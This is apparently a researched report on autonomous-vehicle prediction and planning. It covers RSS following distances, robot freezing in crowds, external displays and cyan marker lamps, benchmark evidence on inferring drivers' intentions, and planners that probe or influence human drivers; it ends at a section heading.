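Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the other values to regulators, so the ones used here are only illustrative. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The terms are then 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, which add up to about 23 metres, or a gap of 1.6 seconds.

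When the gap falls below this distance, the situation is dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake by at least *b*ₘᵢₙ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This prevents a rear-end collision because the gap must shrink to the minimum distance before the cars can collide, and that distance is by definition long enough for the rear car to stop if it responds properly. The same argument applies each time the gap closes again. With several cars nearby, the AV works out the proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit, so it doesn't have to predict how the cars will affect each other.

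Engineers can check this kind of reasoning by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars following the distance rule do not collide. The proof covers only the decisions, and assumes that the AV has measured the gap and the speeds correctly. The researchers also compiled their model into Python code so that the proof still applies, and ran the code in simulation with monitors to detect any deviation from the model. No comparable proof is available for a neural network's forecast that a driver will yield.

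### Reasonable behaviour and possible behaviour

RSS does not protect the AV against everything that other cars could physically do. If the AV allowed for the front car stopping instantly, the last term of the formula would disappear and the minimum distance would rise from 23 to 35 metres at 50 km/h, and from 69 to 118 metres at 100 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this means treating every car ahead as stationary, which isn't possible in normal traffic.

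No distance would make an AV completely safe from the cars alongside it. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop the cars beside it from swerving into it, so an AV that planned for every possible movement could never use such a road. Under RSS, an AV therefore plans for the worst behaviour that is still reasonable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject a rule that lets the AV change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. The 72-metre rule for the left turn could block traffic too, because it requires a gap of more than five seconds. If a car came past every four seconds, the AV would never turn, even if drivers slowed to let it through. To take advantage of this, the AV would have to recognise when a driver had given it the right of way, which is partly a judgment about intention. It could wait until the other car had nearly stopped,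 but by then the driver might have given up and moved off again.

### The freezing robot

Roboticists have studied the same problem in crowds. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings are complex enough, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains how this happens. A simple planner might assume that each person will keep walking at the same velocity, and become less certain the further ahead it predicts. A few seconds ahead, the areas where people might be cover the whole floor and leave no path. Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk, because people approaching shoulder to shoulder block every path through them, although they would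 step aside for the robot. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

The planner makes no allowance for cooperation. Trautman's own planner predicts the movements of the robot and the people together, on the assumption that they will all make room for each other. He tested several planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, his planner did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his did.

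This is good evidence that a machine in a crowd has to count on people's cooperation, but it doesn't easily apply to cars, because a person who fails to step aside may be bruised by a slow robot but killed by a car at 50 km/h. Crosato, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, report that AV planners also freeze, and attribute this to the planners' tendency to overestimate the risk of collision. They propose including Social Value Orientation in the rewards that train the AV, so that engineers can adjust its behaviour towards pedestrians from reckless to extremely prudent. Their diagnosis is compatible with Trautman's, because a planner that doesn't account for pedestrians also avoiding cars will overestimate the risk. Freezing can also get worse over time, since pedestrians learn to take advantage of an AV that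 always stops.

### Rules as limits on a predictor

Supporters of rules can reply that RSS works with any kind of planner, so a learned model can choose the AV's movements while the rule blocks the dangerous ones, much as Waymo's separate safety system checks every path that its model proposes. Prediction then matters mainly for comfort and progress. If the model correctly forecasts that the car ahead will brake, the AV can slow down gently in advance, but it still has its 23-metre gap if the model fails to predict the braking.

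This arrangement makes prediction errors less dangerous, but it can't get a frozen AV moving. If the rule forbids every path through a crowd, the AV stays stopped even when it correctly predicts that people will step aside. How often it freezes therefore depends on the limits the rule sets for reasonable behaviour, and each of those limits is itself a prediction.

The RSS safety proof depends on assumptions about other drivers, including how hard they will brake. Suppose regulators had decided that no driver would reasonably brake harder than 6 m/s², instead of 8. The minimum distance at 50 km/h would then be 19 metres. If the front car did brake at 8 m/s², an AV following at that distance and responding exactly as the rule requires would need another 4 metres to avoid a crash. It might still avoid the crash by braking harder than the required minimum, but the proof would no longer apply.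 Similarly, the RSS formula for two cars heading towards each other in one lane assumes that both drivers will brake, and that the one going the wrong way will brake harder.

Bounds are harder to choose for pedestrians. An AV that assumes anyone on the pavement might run into the road has to crawl past everyone, but if it assumes this only of people who have turned towards the road, it is inferring intentions from body position.

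These predictions are still easier to defend than a guess about one driver, because they concern what nearly all drivers do and researchers can check them by counting how often drivers in recordings brake harder than the limit. They are also public and apply to everyone equally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, with different values for wet or icy roads and for human and automated drivers. But a regulator would have to decide how often braking could exceed the limit. If one emergency stop in 10,000 is harder than *b*ₘₐₓ, the rule doesn't guarantee safety in that stop.

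### Displays on the outside of AVs

An autonomous vehicle (AV) can announce what it plans to do. Engineers have designed lights, symbols, text and sounds for this, called external human-machine interfaces. These interfaces help people predict the AV. They might also help the AV predict people, but only indirectly, because a pedestrian who knows that the car is stopping has less reason to hesitate. Road users rarely signal explicitly today, so the interfaces would mostly add communication rather than replace it.

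Dey (2020) finds that displays generally make an AV's intentions clearer to pedestrians, but designs are hard to compare because studies measure different things. Lee et al. (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for*, list studies in which displays increased trust and sped up decisions to cross.

A faster decision is an improvement only if the car is stopping. Lee and Domeyer describe a virtual-reality experiment by Lau and colleagues in which people crossed earliest, and trusted the AV most, when a display showed that it was yielding. But when the same display appeared on an AV that did not yield, 3 of 31 participants crossed unsafely. Nobody did so when the AV had no display, or one that showed only that it was automated. Three people are too few to estimate a rate, but the result suggests some people will trust a display even when the car's movement contradicts it.

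People also have to understand what a display means. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles*, asked 20 people to rate how well ten signals conveyed different messages, from 1 for "completely disagree" to 6 for "completely agree". These are the average ratings of five of the signals for two messages with opposite implications for a pedestrian:

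| Signal | "I am giving way" | "I will start moving" |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-pulsing light band | 4.58 | 4.25 |
| Fast-pulsing light band with fast beeps | 4.57 | 5.38 |
| Flashing headlights | 4.18 | 3.39 |
| Fast beeps alone | 3.79 | 4.40 |
| Slow-pulsing single lamp | 2.24 | 1.82 |

The light band with beeps had the highest rating for "I will start moving" and nearly tied for the highest for "I am giving way". A pedestrian who mistook the first message for the second could step out just as the car set off. Lee and colleagues suggest that people understood the signal as a general warning that the car was about to do something different.

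The experiment was small, and a technical error left only 11 to 18 ratings for each signal and message. The ratings for "I am giving way" did not differ significantly between signals, and when participants had to choose between pairs of signals, they most often chose flashing headlights for that message. Participants saw the signals outside of traffic, whereas a pedestrian on the street could also see whether the car was slowing. The study shows that pulsing lights are not self-explanatory, but people may still be able to learn what they mean. Lee and colleagues cite work by Habibovic and colleagues in which participants found a light display easy to interpret after a short training course.

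Words and symbols avoid some of this ambiguity, but they have to be large. Lee and colleagues cite a calculation that letters must be at least six inches tall to be legible from 100 feet, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in just over two seconds. Colours can also be ambiguous, since a green light on the front of a car could mean that pedestrians may go or that the car is going (Eisma, Reiff and Kooijman, 2021).

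The timing of a signal also matters. In a simulator study by Gwak and colleagues, which Lee and Domeyer also review, drivers met automated trucks merging onto a motorway. A display that appeared as the merge began made the trucks harder to avoid and led to more abrupt manoeuvres, while one that appeared 300 metres earlier made the trucks easier to avoid.

### When to believe a message

Cars can also exchange messages by radio. An oncoming car could in principle signal that it will yield, so that the AV would not have to infer this from the car's braking. But the AV would need a reason to believe the message, since the other car might face no penalty for sending it and then not yielding.

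In the left-turn game with its original payoffs, "I am yielding" is a more credible announcement than "I am going". Each driver does better if the other yields, so even a driver who would back down has a reason to announce "I am going", and the announcement reveals very little. If the AV believes "I am yielding", it goes, and the sender then gets 0.5 by waiting or 0 by going and crashing. No driver with these payoffs therefore gains by sending that message falsely. Believing the message could still be a mistake if the sender is malicious, has a fault or changes its mind.

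When interests conflict, the AV needs to verify the messages it receives from other cars. A digital signature can show which car sent a message, but not whether the car will do what it announced. The AV can check this by comparing the message with the car's movement, and wait if the car announces that it is yielding but doesn't slow down. The message gives the AV earlier warning, but braking remains the main evidence that the car is yielding. Authorities could also inspect a car's records after a dispute and penalise false messages to discourage lying. These measures don't help with pedestrians or with older cars that have no transmitter.

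An AV can also display a message that it won't act on. If pedestrians keep stepping in front of AVs, an operator might be tempted to display "I will not stop" on a car that would stop. Guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), published in 2018 and 2025, rules out such bluffs. As Lee and Domeyer summarise it, a display should match the vehicle's motion, not advise others what to do, and use no more than three messages. The guidance doesn't settle whether AVs need displays.

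### Standards in 2026

Regulators are now concentrating on a simpler signal, a blue-green lamp showing that a car is driving itself. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that on October 23, 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to allow four to eight steady cyan lamps on each vehicle. The lamps could be on only while the automated system is driving and nobody inside has to watch the road. NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and says it lacks the information to require the lamps. Comments closed on November 25. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* reports that Mercedes-Benz tested similar lamps in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025.

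In June, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted a global framework for automated driving. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) describes common safety requirements, validation criteria and monitoring after cars are on the road. The forum's lighting group has not settled whether to require marker lamps for automated vehicles, and decided in April to continue technical discussions, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June draft specification, would make front and rear lamps mandatory. A later working draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers lamps only "if fitted" and includes a tentative option to prohibit them.

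Marker lamps for automated driving systems (ADS) aren't allowed to flash, so they can't show whether the car is about to yield. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a summary of a proposal from September, lists social acceptance, traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles as the reasons for the lamps.

The lamps might still change how people behave, because many road users don't notice that a car is automated. Lee and Domeyer describe a German study by Harkin and colleagues in which only 18.7% of pedestrians and cyclists correctly identified an apparently driverless car. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS Marker Lamps Questionnaire Survey in China*, a survey of 4,865 people, 83.6% supported marker lamps. But 64% of drivers said they would change lanes to avoid an automated vehicle, 78% of cyclists said they would slow down, and 72% of pedestrians reported hesitating. If people behave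 this way, traffic around an AV with its lamps on will differ from the recordings its predictor was trained on.

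## Does inferring intentions make machines predict and drive better?

Inferring other road users' motives could improve both an autonomous vehicle's forecasts and its driving. Most research has measured only the forecasts, and better forecasts don't always lead to better driving. In simulated dense traffic, vehicles that account for how other road users will react seem to drive better. There is much less evidence that they also need to infer what those road users want.

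In the best-known sceptical studies, which date from 2019 to 2023, several groups found that very simple models did as well as elaborate ones or better.

### Pedestrians who keep walking

The simplest useful way to predict a pedestrian's path is to assume that they will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues tested this rule on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. They also trained neural networks on four scenes and tested them on the fifth, using 3.2 seconds of walking to predict the next 4.8 seconds. The constant-velocity rule, which uses only the last two positions, was off by 0.39 metres on average, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 metres for the two best networks that made a single forecast.

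Nearly all of the rule's lead over the better network came from one scene, Hotel, where the rule's error was 0.27 metres and the network's was 0.47. In the other four scenes, their errors averaged 0.42 and 0.43 metres. Most people in Hotel walked up or down the picture, but people in the other scenes mostly walked across it, and the networks had learned to predict movement across. When Schöller and colleagues rotated the training paths at random and removed information about absolute position, the network's average error fell to 0.41 metres. The rule's lead was therefore partly due to how the networks had been trained.

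Their other tests are harder to dismiss. Networks that received only a pedestrian's latest movement did as well as networks that received the full history, so the earlier seconds gave these networks no usable clue to the person's habits. Adding the past paths of the 12 nearest people raised the better network's error from 0.41 to 0.45 metres. Even providing the neighbours' true future paths didn't help, and in one case a network given those paths still predicted that a pedestrian would walk into people who were standing still.

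A pedestrian's velocity already reflects an intention, since people usually walk towards the place they want to reach. The rule works when that intention stays the same for the next five seconds. It can't predict whether someone standing at the kerb is about to cross, because their velocity is zero either way. The robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) still uses the rule for pedestrians who are walking in straight lines.

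### Why averages hide interaction

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, asked whether predictors advertised as understanding interaction were using it. They took trained models, removed everyone except the road user whose path the model was predicting, and measured how much worse the forecasts became. For Trajectron++, the predictor that Tang and colleagues later examined, the changes in minADE were:

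| Recordings | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in the five scenes above | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Road users on a Stanford campus | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Traffic in Boston and Singapore | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Professional basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |

The units differ between recordings, so figures can be compared only within a row. In the first three rows, the real neighbours made practically no difference to the forecasts, contributing about as much as a person copied in at random from another time or scene. In basketball, where players constantly react to each other, removing the other players raised the error by 36%. The model could therefore learn interaction, but the standard recordings provided little training signal for it. Makansi and colleagues warn that a small contribution doesn't prove that people had no influence on each other, because the model may have failed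 to learn that influence.

An average can hide a large improvement, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 recorded cars are following their lanes, and any decent model predicts their positions with an error of 0.5 metres. The other ten are negotiating with another road user. For those ten, the error is 3 metres for a model that leaves out interaction and 1.5 metres for one that accounts for it. Across all 1,000 cars, the average errors are 0.525 and 0.51 metres. Halving the error in the cases that matter reduces the average by less than 3%, a difference that random variation between training runs could easily hide.

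This is a good reason not to read too much into the pedestrian results, or into a better average, which may come entirely from following lanes more precisely. The two groups of researchers removed neighbours and past movements, the evidence from which a machine would infer motives, rather than an inferred motive itself. Their results therefore show that typical recordings are a poor place to look for a benefit.

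### Good forecasts and bad driving

An open-loop test compares a system's output with a recording, and nothing the system does affects what happens next. In a closed-loop test the system drives, and has to deal with the consequences. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, gave several planners both kinds of test on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score measured how closely a planner matched the path the human driver took over eight seconds. The closed-loop score combined collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Both run from 0 to 100:

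| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, with reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner with the best closed-loop score among those from earlier work | 64 | 72 |
| Car-following rule published in 2000 | 38 | 77 |
| The same rule, with forecasts and 15 candidate paths | 42 | 92 |
| Small network that sees only its route and its own motion | 86 | 54 |

The small network had the best open-loop score even though it received no information about other road users, because drivers mostly react to the road. When the network drove, small errors put it in positions that were not in its training data, where it made larger errors. In one example, it eventually left the road.

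The planner that scored 92 is simple. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 candidate paths, and predicts that everyone else will continue at constant velocity. It simulates each path, scores it for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead. An early version, combined with a learned component that improved its open-loop score, won a competition among 25 teams in 2023.

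Dauner and colleagues found that removing the constant-velocity forecasts lowered the simple planner's score from 92 to 86, which counts against the common reading of their result as evidence that driving needs little prediction. Even these crude forecasts helped, and the experiment doesn't show how much better ones would have added. The open-loop score also concerned the AV's own path, not the paths of other people. The test favoured the simple planner in two other ways. The planner chose its paths with a formula much like the one the benchmark used to score them. The simulated drivers followed the centre of their lanes and were, as Dauner and colleagues acknowledge, unrealistically passive, so the planner had little to gain from inferring what each one intended.

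### Harder tests since 2025

A more direct approach is to give planners perfect forecasts and see whether they drive better. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that they did not, on either the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios or interPlan, a set of more interactive and unusual ones. If a perfect forecast doesn't help a planner, inferring intentions can't help it by improving the forecast. The study attributes the result to current planners often failing to use the forecasts they are given. Many of the learned planners produced such poor candidate paths that they had no good one to choose, even with a perfect forecast.

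*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined the internals of driving models and found a more encouraging result. When the researchers replaced a model's mistaken internal predictions of nearby vehicles with correct ones, the model often changed its route or speed sensibly, and its planned paths led to fewer collisions. In near-collisions, the models had started attending to the dangerous vehicle too late. The two results are compatible if correct forecasts help mainly in the few situations where the model's own forecast is badly wrong. The reduction in collisions was measured in the models' internal representations, so it is weaker evidence than fewer collisions during a drive.

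Some of the researchers behind the 2025 study then built a harder benchmark. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, drew two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. They chose one set at random and filled the other with the most interactive scenes, judged by features such as how many other paths crossed the AV's and how often a collision was less than three seconds away. A planner scored zero on a scene if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. These are the average scores, out of 100, in traffic that mixed cautious, normal and aggressive drivers:

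| Planner | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The rule-based planner with 15 candidate paths | 61 | 25 |
| Planner trained by trial and error against copies of itself | 60 | 51 |
| Combination of the two | 68 | 57 |

The first two planners score almost the same on random scenes, but on interactive ones the learned planner scores twice as high as the other. This supports the suspicion that the older benchmark, on which the rule-based planner still scores 92, hardly tested interaction.

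The rule-based planner may have failed because it can't change lanes, rather than because it predicts people badly. The formula that selected the interactive scenes gave double weight to those in which the AV had to turn or change lanes. Neither planner has a component that infers motives, and the combination, which did best, checks its options by assuming that everyone else will continue at constant velocity. The benchmark shows that negotiating with other drivers takes some skill, and that a planner can acquire a good deal of that skill without inferring what they want.

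The same tests suggest where recognising other drivers' dispositions could be useful. The learned planner almost never collided with copies of itself, but it had learned to deal with only one type of driver. It caused about ten times as many collisions among cars that followed a simple car-following rule, and more training did not fix this. All five planners that Distelzweig and colleagues tested also did worse on the interactive scenes when the other drivers were cautious than when they were aggressive. Cautious drivers who hesitate can block the road for a planner that is waiting for them. An AV that recognised such a driver could go first, although simply responding to the hesitation might work just as well.

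### What happens without the inference

The clearest way to measure the value of inferred intentions is to remove them from a system and change nothing else. Li and colleagues came close to this with their left-turn planner, which labels each approaching driver's style and intention. They compared it with a version without the labels over 1,000 simulated turns. The labels raised the average completion rate, the share of turns finished within 25 seconds without a collision, by 76.9%. The benefit remained significant when both versions could also forecast the other cars' paths, so the labels did more than substitute for a forecast.

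Li and colleagues then falsified the labels. When they changed about half of the "conservative" labels to "aggressive", the autonomous vehicle had fewer collisions but ran out of time more often. Changing "aggressive" labels to "conservative" caused more collisions. This shows that the planner was using the labels. In the unaltered system, most collisions came from wrong labels or wrong forecasts.

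The inference also helped when the mix of drivers changed. The researchers had trained the planner with equal numbers of conservative and aggressive drivers, and it kept a large advantage when 70% or 90% were aggressive. The full system, trained at a four-way junction, did about as well at a T-junction as a version trained at the T-junction. This is some evidence that motives carry over to new places, a claim that could not be tested on the 92 merges from Highway 101.

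But the simulator was almost ideal for the method. It had the two driver types built in, and during training it gave the planner each driver's true type and intention, which no sensor could supply on a real road. The version without labels had to learn these from its successes and failures, so some of the 76.9% may come from better training information. The network's design also mattered. A version that inferred the labels from each car's history separately, without modelling the relations between cars, did much worse.

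Studies of dense merging compare whole planners, so it is hard to say what the inference contributed. Hu and colleagues simulated a busy stretch of Highway 101 where the AV had to change lanes three times within a short distance to reach an exit. In 600 attempts per planner, MPCFormer succeeded 94.7% of the time, a planner trained by trial and error 71%, and a rule-based planner that only reacted to other cars 39%. Though cautious, the rule-based planner collided in nearly 18% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for MPCFormer. But MPCFormer has strict limits on how close it may come to other cars, which probably explain much of this difference. MPCFormer also doesn't represent anyone's motives, so its success supports the data-driven view at least as much.

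Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, built a planner around intentions. It keeps a probability for each of three intentions the other driver might have (aggressive, neutral or cooperative). Each intention covers several ways of moving, so a cooperative driver might brake gently or suddenly. After each observation, the planner uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the intentions and of the ways of moving. If uncertainty remains, it probes the other driver, as Mustafa and colleagues' planner does, as long as the worst outcomes stay within a risk limit.

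In 500 simulated merges, this planner succeeded 96% of the time and took about two seconds, while three rival planners succeeded 82% to 92% of the time and took about five to seven seconds. At a junction without signals, it succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 78% to 88% for the rivals. Two of the rivals also probed other drivers to learn about them, so this isn't a clean comparison of planners that infer intentions with planners that don't. The simulated humans also responded to probing in a fixed, predictable way, which makes them much easier to read than real people.

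The method is least reliable in dense traffic at very high speed, where an AV would most need to know who will let it in. In those conditions, the AV had little opportunity to probe other drivers, misjudged aggressive ones and sometimes crashed. Chakravarty and colleagues hope that planning several probes ahead will help.

### Crashes after a misread intention

In at least two crashes, operators of self-driving cars have acknowledged that the car wrongly predicted what another driver would do. In February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, hit the side of a city bus while moving around sandbags in its lane. Google said the car had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield. The company then changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield, in effect assigning a disposition to a type of vehicle.

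The second crash happened in San Francisco in June 2022, when a car operated by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, was making an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching in a lane meant for right turns. The Cruise car expected it to turn right and stopped partway through its own turn, but the other car went straight and the two collided. The other car was traveling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, a cue that it would not turn despite its lane. Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles, telling NHTSA that in such turns the software could predict another vehicle's path incorrectly or respond too little to a sudden change of path.

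Some failures of prediction have nothing to do with intentions. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Waymo's software had mispredicted how the pickup would move, but no driver was controlling the pickup, so the software could not have misread its driver's intention. In the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software never identified her as a pedestrian and did not predict her path correctly. This was mainly a failure of recognition, which has to come before any guess about intentions.

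These cases show that a misread intention can cause a crash, but not how often it does. Crash reports usually describe the vehicles' movements and the damage, and rarely include what the software expected. The cases also don't show that a system with an explicit model of motives would have done better. Google's car made a reasonable inference about who would yield, and its human test driver also expected the bus to slow or stop.

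### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would use one planner and vary only the information it receives about other drivers' intentions or dispositions. One version would receive no labels, a second would receive inferred labels, and a third would receive the true ones. A fourth would receive labels taken at random from other drivers, to check that any benefit came from the labels' content. All four should have the same training data, including the true labels, so that the first version could also use them to improve its ordinary forecasts. Otherwise the test would have the same weakness as the left-turn study.

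The planners would then have to drive in merges and unprotected turns, chosen because the right action depends on what someone else does. Collisions are rare even in these cases, so researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 2% to 1% at the usual significance level. They should also count deadlocks and delays.

Realistic human reactions are the hardest part to supply. Distelzweig and colleagues scored their simulated drivers for realism on a scale where real recordings score 0.80. A model trained to imitate human driving scored 0.74 on the interactive scenes, but nobody knows the dispositions of the drivers it produces. The drivers with adjustable styles, whose dispositions the experimenters know, scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Researchers could instead put people in linked driving simulators, as Markkula and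 colleagues did, and vary how much of a hurry they are in and how much they gain by letting others go first. Thousands of such encounters would be expensive, so researchers might use people to check the results of a larger simulation.

If even the true disposition didn't improve the driving, engineers could stop trying to infer it for that planner. If the true disposition helped but the inferred one didn't, the information would be valuable but too hard to obtain in the few seconds available. The strongest evidence for inferring motives would be a benefit that grew at junctions and in traffic unlike the training data, where supporters of the approach expect a purely data-driven predictor to fail.

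## How people respond when a machine predicts and influences them

An autonomous vehicle's (AV's) prediction about another driver often changes what that driver does, because the AV acts on the prediction and the driver sees the action. If an AV about to turn left predicts that an oncoming driver will keep going, it waits. The driver sees a stationary car and keeps going, as predicted. If the AV had predicted that the same driver would yield, it would have edged forward, and the driver might have braked, making that prediction correct too.

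An AV can therefore have an excellent prediction record without learning much about people. If it always expects others to go first and waits, they mostly will, so its logs will contain little evidence of who would have let it in. People also respond to the AV's behavior. A driver can adjust to one AV within seconds, and over months people in a city can learn how AVs generally behave and change how they drive and walk around them.

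### Planning around the driver's response

Most early planners forecast the traffic and then kept out of its way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this makes cars defensive and hard for others to read. Their planner treats the other driver's response as something the car can partly control. It first learns what drivers find rewarding, by inverse reinforcement learning from people driving in a simulator. For each plan *a* that the car might follow, it then works out the driver's best response, *b*(*a*), and picks the plan with the best result for the car:

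choose *a* to maximise R_car(*a*, *b*(*a*)), where *b*(*a*) is the *b* that maximises R_driver(*a*, *b*)

The car carries out only the first moment of the plan and then repeats the calculation.

Suppose a self-driving car can change lanes in front of another driver, and staying in its lane carries a penalty of 3 for the car (the figures are invented). If it changes lanes, the driver can brake, with a penalty of 1, or keep going and risk a crash, with a penalty of 20. A planner that assumes the driver will hold a steady speed predicts a crash and keeps the car in its lane. The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built predicts that the driver will brake to avoid the larger penalty, so it changes lanes.

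The same calculation produced several other manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car blocked two lanes to get a driver to use a third, and it backed up slightly at a junction to get a driver to go first.

Ten licensed drivers then met the car in a simple simulator. The researchers rewarded the car for having a particular effect on the driver, such as lowering their speed. Drivers slowed down, changed lanes and went first at the junction significantly more often or more strongly than without this reward, though they didn't respond exactly as the model predicted. The study shows that a planner can produce an effect on people chosen by its designers. It is weaker evidence that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination sooner would affect real drivers as planned, because the researchers showed that only with simulated drivers.

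The model also assumes that the driver knows what the car will do over the next few moments. In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues argue that people predict much more coarsely, by recognising a broad pattern such as "merging" or "staying in lane". Their program sorts recent movements into a small set of these patterns, and in an initial user study its estimates were closer to people's predictions than those of earlier methods. If a slight drift towards the next lane still looks like staying in lane, even a courteous driver has no reason to brake.

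### Whose costs the planner counts

In the lane-change example, the planner uses the driver's penalties for braking and crashing only to predict what the driver will do. If a lorry close behind raises the driver's penalty for braking from 1 to 5, the driver still prefers braking to a crash, so the car still moves over. This spares the car a penalty of 3 but imposes a penalty of 5 on the driver.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that as this kind of planning improves, cars go from too conservative to too aggressive. It proposes penalising the car for any inconvenience it adds for the other driver. If the driver's inconvenience counts as much as the car's, the car moves over when making the driver brake adds 1 unit of inconvenience, but stays in its lane when it adds 5. Cars with the penalty left more space when merging in front of a driver. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy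 Lane Merging* (2018) goes further and has the car maximise a combination of both drivers' rewards, on the grounds that people often slow down to let others in.

Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that influencing people is more efficient, and in many settings safer, than treating them as moving obstacles. The article also applies the idea to whole road networks, where AVs that take longer routes, or rides priced to encourage this, could reduce congestion for everyone. In traffic simulations, average delay in the best outcome with altruistic AVs was a quarter of that in the worst outcome with selfish ones. Comparing the best case with the worst makes the benefit look large, but the result does show that AVs could affect drivers who never meet one, by changing which roads are quickest.

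### Nudging to find out who will yield

A planner that relies on drivers to brake needs to know which ones are paying attention. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had the car find out by acting. The car keeps a probability that the driver is attentive and updates it by Bayes' rule as the driver reacts. Its reward for a plan is:

H(before) − H(after) + *λ* × progress and safety

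H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The weight *λ* sets how much the car's ordinary goals count relative to learning about the driver.

Suppose attentive and distracted drivers are equally common. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds drive on in the same way, so the car learns nothing about which kind a driver is. If it nudges towards the driver's lane, say 90% of attentive drivers and 20% of distracted ones slow down. A driver who slows down then has an 82% chance of being attentive, and one who doesn't has an 11% chance. On average, the nudge removes about 0.4 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

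The car in the study probed whether drivers were paying attention by nudging into their lane on a highway, braking in front of them, and inching into a junction. Eight drivers aged 21 to 26 took part in a simulator, paying attention in some runs and playing a phone game in others. Across all runs, including those in which the car only watched, it put the probability that a driver was attentive at an average of 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Its estimates were significantly better for both attentive and distracted drivers when it probed. It also backed off when drivers were distracted, by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply, or stopping at the junction and even reversing.

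Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, combined the two methods and report that probing made the car more efficient as well as better informed. Probing can also help the person being probed. In one simulation, the car slowed and moved aside to see whether a driver wanted to merge, which let the driver merge sooner.

An autonomous vehicle (AV) can misjudge what a driver wants even after watching them for a long time. A driver stuck behind an AV travels at the AV's speed whether or not they would like to go faster. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) points out that a passive system will conclude that the driver is content. Its simulated AV probes for the speed the driver wants. If that speed is high, the AV gets the driver to change lanes by braking in front of them beside a wide gap in the next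 lane.

Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, in *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, applied similar planning to a pedestrian at an unsignalled crossing. Their car gets no reward for information itself, so it learns about the pedestrian only when that helps it to cross safely and quickly. Earlier research found that human drivers, when in doubt, slow down and then watch the pedestrian. The simulated car tended to keep its speed instead, which in effect claimed priority. Cautious pedestrians gave way, while reckless ones sped up. In another simulation, the car could flash its headlights to offer the pedestrian priority. It did so often, although each flash carried a penalty, and the two agreed sooner on who would go first. An explicit signal can therefore partly replace a probe if pedestrians understand it, as these simulated ones were designed to. The 46 road trials used a real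 car, but the pedestrian was a dummy on a remote-controlled base.

### Limiting the risk of a probe

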